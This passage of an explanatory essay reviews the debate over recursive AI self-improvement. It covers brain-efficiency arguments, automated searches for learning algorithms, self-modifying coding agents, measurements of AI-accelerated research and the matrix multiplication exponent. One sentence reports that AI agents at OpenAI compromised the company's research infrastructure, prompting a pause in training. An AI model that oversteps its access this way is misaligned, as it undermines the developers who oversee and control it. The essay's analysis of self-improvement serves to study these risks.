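Byrnes draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that a fairly simple core of intelligence exists, that language models lack it, and that the human cortex proves it is possible. He describes the cortex as a roughly uniform learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, that starts out random. The rules for building it fit in a small genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets with the same design. No published theory explains the algorithm well enough for anyone to build a useful imitation.

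Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train an AI based on this algorithm to human level, using a thousandth of the computation that developers used for language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of that year, took about 2.5 × 10^24 operations to train. A thousandth of that, spread over twenty years, is about 4 × 10^12 operations per second. This is a little below the bottom of Carlsmith's range, so Byrnes is assuming that the brain needs less computation than most estimates suggest.

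Byrnes thinks that once such an AI does anything impressive, it will take at most about 30 person-years of research to make it far more capable than people. His reason is that engineers could give a machine running the brain's own algorithm more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious and less interested in gossip, and copy it. He expects a dramatic rise in intelligence because he thinks evolution found an excellent learning algorithm, so his argument doesn't require the brain to be badly designed.

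Commenters on *Foom & Doom 1* questioned whether the cortex holds any such secret. One cited the neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge, who thinks machine learning has already discovered many of the cortex's main principles. The commenter added that several newer types of network match the Transformer but don't clearly beat it, which suggests that most gains come from scale. Another replied that all these networks might share a limitation of the general approach. A third thought the cortex was much the same kind of thing as a Transformer, and suspected that the important differences lie in the brain regions beneath it.

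One objection is that if a powerful algorithm can run on so little hardware, someone should have found it by now. One commenter put the cost of a human lifetime's computation at about $200,000, so many research groups could already afford to experiment at that scale. Byrnes answers that simple ideas can take a long time to find. His example is the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that dates from 1859. In his view, mathematicians' long failure to prove it doesn't mean that a proof has to be complicated.

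Byrnes also predicted that language models would have trouble getting beyond existing human knowledge, because their power comes from imitating text. They have since gone beyond it in mathematics. This weakens his case that they are the wrong kind of system, but not his observation that the brain learns from far less data. If anything, better models make it more likely that an AI will find the missing algorithm, which he considers unlikely.

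### How far away are the limits?

The software developer Jacob Cannell thinks the brain leaves much less room for improvement. In *Brain Efficiency* (2022), he argues that the brain computes nearly as efficiently as physics allows for an organ of its size running on about 20 watts. If so, an AI that matches the brain will already have made most of the possible gains, and further progress should be slow. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he applies this argument to Yudkowsky's scenario, disputing that an AI could go from the ability of one person to that of a whole civilization within days or hours.

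Critics replied that efficient hardware can run an inefficient program. A well-made calculator that adds 7 to itself a thousand times uses little energy per step but wastes nearly all of it, because it could multiply instead. Cannell also argued that the brain's algorithms are good, citing the success of deep learning, which took its networks from neuroscience. But if brains are close to the best design, he expects AI to use brainlike amounts of data and computation. This may turn out to be roughly right for computation, since V3 falls within the uncertainty, but for data it has so far been wrong by a factor of at least ten thousand.

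Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) arrives at a very different figure. It estimates that better software alone could make AI training about a trillion times more efficient. The calculation has two parts:

1. A human lifetime of learning takes about 10^24 operations. The note assumes that GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each of its operations is as useful as one of the brain's, AI could become 10^5 times more efficient just by matching people.
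2. The brain isn't the limit. People spend little of their time on focused study, their data could be better, and their algorithms could be too. These improvements might add another factor of 10^4 to 10^10.

Together they give 10^9 to 10^15, with 10^12 in the middle.

The assumption about GPT-6 now looks high. OpenAI has released GPT-6 models, but the largest training run Epoch AI lists is still Grok 4's, which is 1/200 of the assumed size. Using Grok 4's figure reduces the first part to about 500 and the midpoint to about 10^10, which would still be an enormous factor. Forethought calls the estimate rough.

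Only the second part is about surpassing the brain, and it is the weaker one. Forethought supports it partly by arguing that evolution is a blind search. The trillionfold figure therefore partly assumes the headroom claim and can't serve as independent evidence for it. The point about study time is better. Someone who studied for ten hours a day from childhood would probably learn more than most people do, and a machine could keep that up without getting bored. But studying more is a way of using the brain better, and it would help even if the brain's design were perfect.

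### An awkward result for the early argument

Yudkowsky expected a well-designed mind to need less data than a person and much less computation than a brain. Since then, thousands of engineers have worked on the problem with enormous budgets, and every system with broad abilities has needed at least ten thousand times as many words as a person hears by age twenty. The brain is still the best known system for learning many different things from little data, which is hard to reconcile with calling it "a completely crap design".

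A defender of Yudkowsky's view can fairly answer that deep learning is crude too, so the brain's advantage over it is no great distinction, and both may be far from the best possible. But the failure to match the brain's sample efficiency is still some evidence against his view. If evolution had left obvious flaws in the way brains learn, as Yudkowsky believed, engineers who were free to start again should have found it easier to do better.

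The same evidence shows that today's AI has a lot of room to improve. An AI that learned as much from each page as a person does, and could also read everything ever written, would probably be far more capable than any current model. We know such sample efficiency is possible because people have it. The strongest evidence that AI can still improve a great deal is therefore how well evolution designed the brain, rather than the brain's flaws.

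Evidence that machines can exceed the brain itself is more mixed. Models can store more facts per connection, pool what their copies learn and run on as much hardware as their owners can pay for. These large advantages may be enough for machines to surpass people in nearly every field, but they would exist even if evolution had found the best possible learning algorithm for a brain. The clearest evidence that machines can learn better than brains from limited experience is still a set of programs that each learn one Atari game from two hours of play.

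## Machine search for better learning algorithms, 2020 to 2026

Engineers who want a better learning method than the brain's can have a computer write, test and select learning algorithms. Byrnes doubted that this kind of automatic search would do the real design work. Since 2020 several teams have tried it, with methods ranging from random mutation to changes proposed by a language model. By 2026 AI was also doing much of the everyday research at the companies that build it, which provided the first real evidence on the recursion claim.

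### Evolving a learning program from nothing

The closest imitation of natural selection came from Google. Real, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *AutoML-Zero*, started with empty programs and let mutation and selection write complete learning algorithms. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from each example. The instructions came from a list of 65 mathematical operations, most of which students meet by the end of high school. The list left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning. The search repeated a simple cycle:

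1. Remove the oldest program in the population.
2. Pick ten programs at random and copy the one that learns best.
3. Usually, mutate the copy by adding or deleting an instruction, changing a number or memory address, or rewriting a whole part at random.

Good programs are rare in this space. On one of the easiest problems, fitting a linear formula to data, only about one random program in ten million beat a simple hand-written method. Evolution was five times as efficient as random guessing on that problem, and its advantage grew on harder ones. When the data came from a small neural network, evolution wrote a two-layer network and the backpropagation code to train it. But for that experiment, Real and colleagues had allowed only the operations such a network needs.

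They then restored nearly the full list and ran the search on 10,000 processor cores for five days. At 2,000 programs per core per second, that is almost 10^13 in total. The best program told pairs of image categories apart with 84.1 percent accuracy, compared with 82.2 percent for a hand-designed two-layer network tuned with the same amount of computation. But a two-layer network was decades out of date, and the search space could not express convolution, the operation behind AlexNet. Researchers already knew the winning program's methods, such as normalizing gradients and combining weights from different moments in training.

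Google's next search began from a human design. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a better optimizer, the formula that turns gradients into changes in a network's parameters. They started with a version of Adam, the standard optimizer, and mutated it for about 3,000 chip-days. After people had removed the superfluous steps from the winning program, the result was Lion. Apart from a term that gradually shrinks the parameters, its rule is

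new parameters = old parameters − η × sign(0.9 × average of past gradients + 0.1 × current gradient)

The sign is +1 or −1, so every parameter moves by the same amount whether its slope is steep or shallow. Lion needs only half as much memory for its averages as Adam, which also tracks the squared gradients to adjust the size of each step.

Lion cut the computation needed for training by a factor of up to five for some image classifiers and up to 2.3 for some image generators. On language models it did about as well as Adam or slightly better. Chen and colleagues also found cases where the gain was small or could have been due to chance. They had run the search on small models, and *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) warns that an optimizer found this way may not carry over to full-scale language models. A human researcher, Keller Jordan, designed Muon, the optimizer that has since replaced Adam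 in some very large training runs.

### A learned rule for learning from rewards

The strongest result from an automatic search appeared in *Nature* in October 2025. Junhyuk Oh and colleagues at Google DeepMind searched for a reinforcement learning rule, which tells an agent how to change in response to the rewards its actions bring. In most human-designed rules, the agent predicts its future reward and favors actions that turn out better than predicted.

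Oh and colleagues replaced the formula with a second neural network, which takes in a stretch of the agent's experience and outputs targets for the agent's action probabilities and predictions. Some of these predictions have no preassigned meaning, so the search also has to find useful things to predict. Many agents learned to play Atari games with the current version of the rule. Gradient descent then worked backward through their learning to find changes to the rule that would increase their reward.

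The search ran for 64 hours on 1,024 cores of Google's specialized chips. It used about as much game experience as three ordinary experiments on the 57 games. The resulting rule scored higher on those games than every published human-designed rule, including the one in MuZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero. It also outscored them on ProcGen, a set of 16 games not used in the search.

The search's success is good evidence that human researchers had left room for improvement in a field they had worked on for decades. It is much weaker evidence about the brain. The agents played each game for far longer than the two hours that EfficientZero, a human-designed program, needed to match people. People also chose the form of the rule and what information it received. The search followed gradients, so its success can't be credited to random mutation.

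### When a language model proposes the mutations

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced, keeps the evolutionary cycle but replaces random mutation with suggestions from the Gemini language models. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a later study of the system, describes its loop as one that "mimics natural selection". It works as follows:

1. A person supplies a starting program, instructions and an evaluator, which is a test that gives any new program a score.
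2. The system takes some of the better programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Gemini reads them and proposes changes to the code.
4. The evaluator runs the changed programs and scores them.
5. The best working programs go into the database, and the cycle starts again.

If the system kept only the highest-scoring program, it could get stuck on one idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the system can instead develop several populations of programs separately or save the best program of each kind, such as the best short one and the best long one.

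These changes are informed, unlike the random copying errors described in Yudkowsky's 2007 essays. Gemini is given the program it is changing and has learned from a vast amount of human code what usually works. It can also alter several interdependent parts together. In one search for ways to multiply matrices, it changed the optimizer, the starting weights and the loss function over a series of 15 mutations. DeepMind estimated in a technical paper that a few thousand proposals can be enough. AutoML-Zero tested trillions of programs, but the two systems worked on such different problems that the difference in these numbers doesn't measure the value of informed mutation.

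Selection is still essential, because many of Gemini's proposals fail and the evaluator discards them. The method therefore works only on problems where a computer can score an answer. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. The method matched the best known answer in about 75 percent of cases and improved on it in 20 percent.

AlphaEvolve has also improved the training of the models it runs on. It sped up one piece of code used to train Gemini by 23 percent, which shortened Gemini's training by 1 percent. That code must have taken up only about a twentieth of the training time, so even cutting its running time to zero would have saved only about 5 percent. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that by May 2026 engineers regularly used the system in designing Google's next AI chips. These are real feedback loops, but training a model 1 percent faster doesn't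 in itself make it better at finding further savings.

### Random mutation at the scale of billions of parameters

Random search has also done better than experts expected. An evolution strategy makes random changes to a network's parameters and scores the results. Most researchers assumed that this could not work on large language models, because billions of parameters allow too many directions of change. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025), Qiu, Gan and colleagues used an evolution strategy to adjust every parameter of models with billions of parameters, without backpropagation.

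They made about 30 copies of a model in each round, added small random numbers to all the parameters of each copy and scored the copies on a task. *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) gives the update:

new parameters = old parameters + α × average of (score × random change)

Here α sets the size of the step, and the scores are relative to the group's average. The model moves toward the random changes in copies that did better than average and away from the changes in copies that did worse. The update therefore uses all 30 copies, including those that did worse, instead of keeping only the best one. On several kinds of task, including mathematical reasoning, the method was competitive with the reinforcement learning that developers normally use.

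Thirty random directions cover almost none of a space with billions of dimensions. The method probably works because pretraining has already given the model most of the skills it needs, so a great many small changes can bring them out. If so, the landscape around a pretrained model resembles the first switch panel, where a mindless searcher does well. Pretraining itself used gradient descent, and these results don't show that random perturbation could have replaced it at that scale.

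### An agent that rewrites its own code

None of these searches improved itself. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues built in 2025, came closer to doing so. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed a "Gödel machine", a program that would rewrite itself whenever it could prove the change was an improvement. Such proofs are hardly ever possible in practice, so the 2025 version tests its changes instead.

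The search begins with a coding agent, made up of a language model and the ordinary code that gives the model its tools and instructions. The agent analyzes its own failures and edits that code, and each new version is scored on a programming test. An archive keeps the working versions, including mediocre ones, because a mediocre version may lead to a good one later. Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The best agent had gained better tools for editing files, and it wrote several solutions and chose among them.

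Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent, rather than its descendants, made all the changes. It scored 39 percent, 11 points below the full system. That gap is the closest thing to a controlled measurement of what recursion adds, but each run cost about $22,000 and the researchers could not afford many repeats. The archive mattered more, since the system scored only 23 percent without it.

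The language model inside the agent never changed, so the agent could only get better at using a model that someone else had trained. In the terms of the 2008 debate, most of the meta level was still protected.

### How well AI chooses experiments

To improve the model itself, an AI has to do AI research, which involves deciding which experiments are worth running as well as writing code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured skill at choosing experiments on eight research tasks, such as selecting text to train a small language model on. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second AI, the same in every run, wrote all the code. Each attempt could use one chip for 40 hours. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the study compared the models with the best human attempt on each task.

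Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Being twice as efficient means reaching the same score in half the chip time. The leading models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that. An average run by Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

The quality of the models' final solutions has improved much more slowly than the speed at which they reach good ones, doubling every 14.6 months with no acceleration. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, as often happens in real research, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though the sample was too small to be sure. Models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation.

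None of the 540 classified model solutions contained a component new to the research literature. Most of the successful ones combined known methods. The experts' solutions contained no new components either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little for a new idea to succeed. The tasks don't test the ability to choose a research problem.

### What the laboratories report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organization used 3.1 eight-hour days of AI agent work for every day of human work. In January, the agents mostly wrote code. By August they were doing more of every kind of research task, including monitoring experiments, but very little high-level planning. OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. People still set priorities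 and judge which results to pursue. They also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise reports that the company delegates a growing share of development work to AI. It adds that no AI can yet design its own successor without people, and that such an AI is "not inevitable".

Hours of agent work are a poor measure of progress, because an agent can spend a whole day on something useless. The evaluation group METR therefore tried to estimate how much faster the models themselves were improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data and interviews with employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the findings. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's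 models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised METR. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. Most of that came from AI helping human researchers, and AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training by itself.

### Faster research and self-sustaining research

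According to the recursion claim, progress should keep accelerating, and a single doubling in speed doesn't show that. Suppose a company's models used to improve by 10 points a year on some scale. If AI tools double the pace, the models improve by 20 points a year, and that rate could stay the same indefinitely. In an explosion, the yearly gain would keep growing, to 40 and then 80, because each new model speeds up the work on the next.

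*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines a recursive gain as one in which a system helps build a successor that can make similar improvements with less work, or larger ones with the same resources. Full self-improvement requires such gains to continue from one system to the next. Research can speed up without a recursive gain, for example when a company buys more chips or runs more agents in parallel. Improvements also tend to get harder to find, which can cancel out the benefit of doing more research.

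In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) compared these two forces and concluded that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, although it seems to be getting stronger. According to the figures behind this conclusion, from Jaffe and Sherburn, each additional point on Epoch AI's index of general capability has to increase the effective amount of research by about 17 percent for the acceleration to sustain itself. The speedups that companies have reported imply an increase of about 9 percent.

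That estimate left out the choice of experiments. When Jaffe and Sherburn added their own measurements, the loop became self-sustaining for most plausible values of the benefit of better researchers, which is also uncertain. But this assumes that the trend since December continues, that it also applies to far larger experiments, and that AI directs everything. If a third of research spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only for the higher values. If experiments also take more than about 30 percent of spending, it doesn't sustain itself for any of them. Leading companies probably spend more than that on experiments, so the result depends on how completely they can automate the work.

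### The 2008 jump

Even a self-sustaining loop need not resemble the jump Yudkowsky described in 2008, which one project would make in days or weeks. METR measured an acceleration over about a year at a company with thousands of employees and a very large supply of chips. OpenAI also reports faster research, so the speedup is not confined to one project.

Computation explains much of the difference. The AI that Yudkowsky imagined improves itself by rewriting its code, which takes hours. Today's developers have to train a model to test an idea, and OpenAI expects computation to become a tighter limit as AI removes other delays. People can also slow the process down, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when it stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after agents compromised its research infrastructure. This is an example of what Chalmers called a defeater.

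Hanson argued in 2008 that discoveries would leak to competitors and keep any project's lead small. Anthropic evidently worries about such leaks, because it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A lead that depends on secrecy could still become large if a self-sustaining loop began inside one company, because a few months' advantage would matter much more than it does now.

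In 2002, Yudkowsky allowed for a gradual start, so this one doesn't refute him, but it does count against his picture of a small team setting off the process with a few insights. Every stage so far has required the people and chips at the largest companies.

### Matrix multiplication and the distance to the limit

How far such a process could go depends on how much better the best possible algorithms are than the present ones. OpenAI's models have now produced an answer for one basic problem, multiplying matrices, which are rectangular tables of numbers. Neural networks spend most of their time on this operation. The usual method takes about n³ operations to multiply two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger matrix lowers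 the exponent from 3 to about 2.81.

Researchers spent the next half century further lowering the exponent of matrix multiplication. Progress since 1987 had been small and "extremely difficult to obtain", the computer scientist François Le Gall said in Quanta Magazine's *New breakthrough brings matrix multiplication closer to ideal* (2024). The record stood at 2.371339. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the product of two n × n matrices has n² entries, and Alman and Li (2026) note that researchers often conjectured that its true value was 2.

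In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated proof that a matrix multiplication exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, is achievable, and several mathematicians soon proved it in other ways. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) gives an explicit algorithm that achieves it. In November OpenAI added a proof that no method can do better and formalized the exponent in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that this second proof assumes a faster algorithm exists and uses it to compress certain networks of calculations repeatedly, until they are smaller than is possible.

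| Method | Exponent | Operations for n = 1 million, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 3 | 10^18 |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.81 | 7 × 10^16 |
| Record before autumn 2026 | 2.371 | 1.7 × 10^14 |
| Best possible | 2.25 | 3 × 10^13 |
| What many expected | 2 | 10^12 |

The exponent describes growth for very large tables, so the result has little effect on practical computing. But it is a clear case where the difficulty of a search did not show how much improvement was left. Someone who took the slow progress since 1987 as a sign that the record was close to the limit would have missed a fivefold saving in the example above. Blaming the slow progress on weak search and expecting an exponent of 2 would have meant hoping for a saving of about 170-fold, when only a third of the hoped-for reduction in the exponent was possible.

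In 2015 researchers proved that the main method behind the records could not get much below 2.37, but a different method passed that limit. The limit of 9/4 applies to every method, however intelligent the searcher, and it required a separate proof about the problem itself. Nobody has proved a comparable limit for learning from experience.
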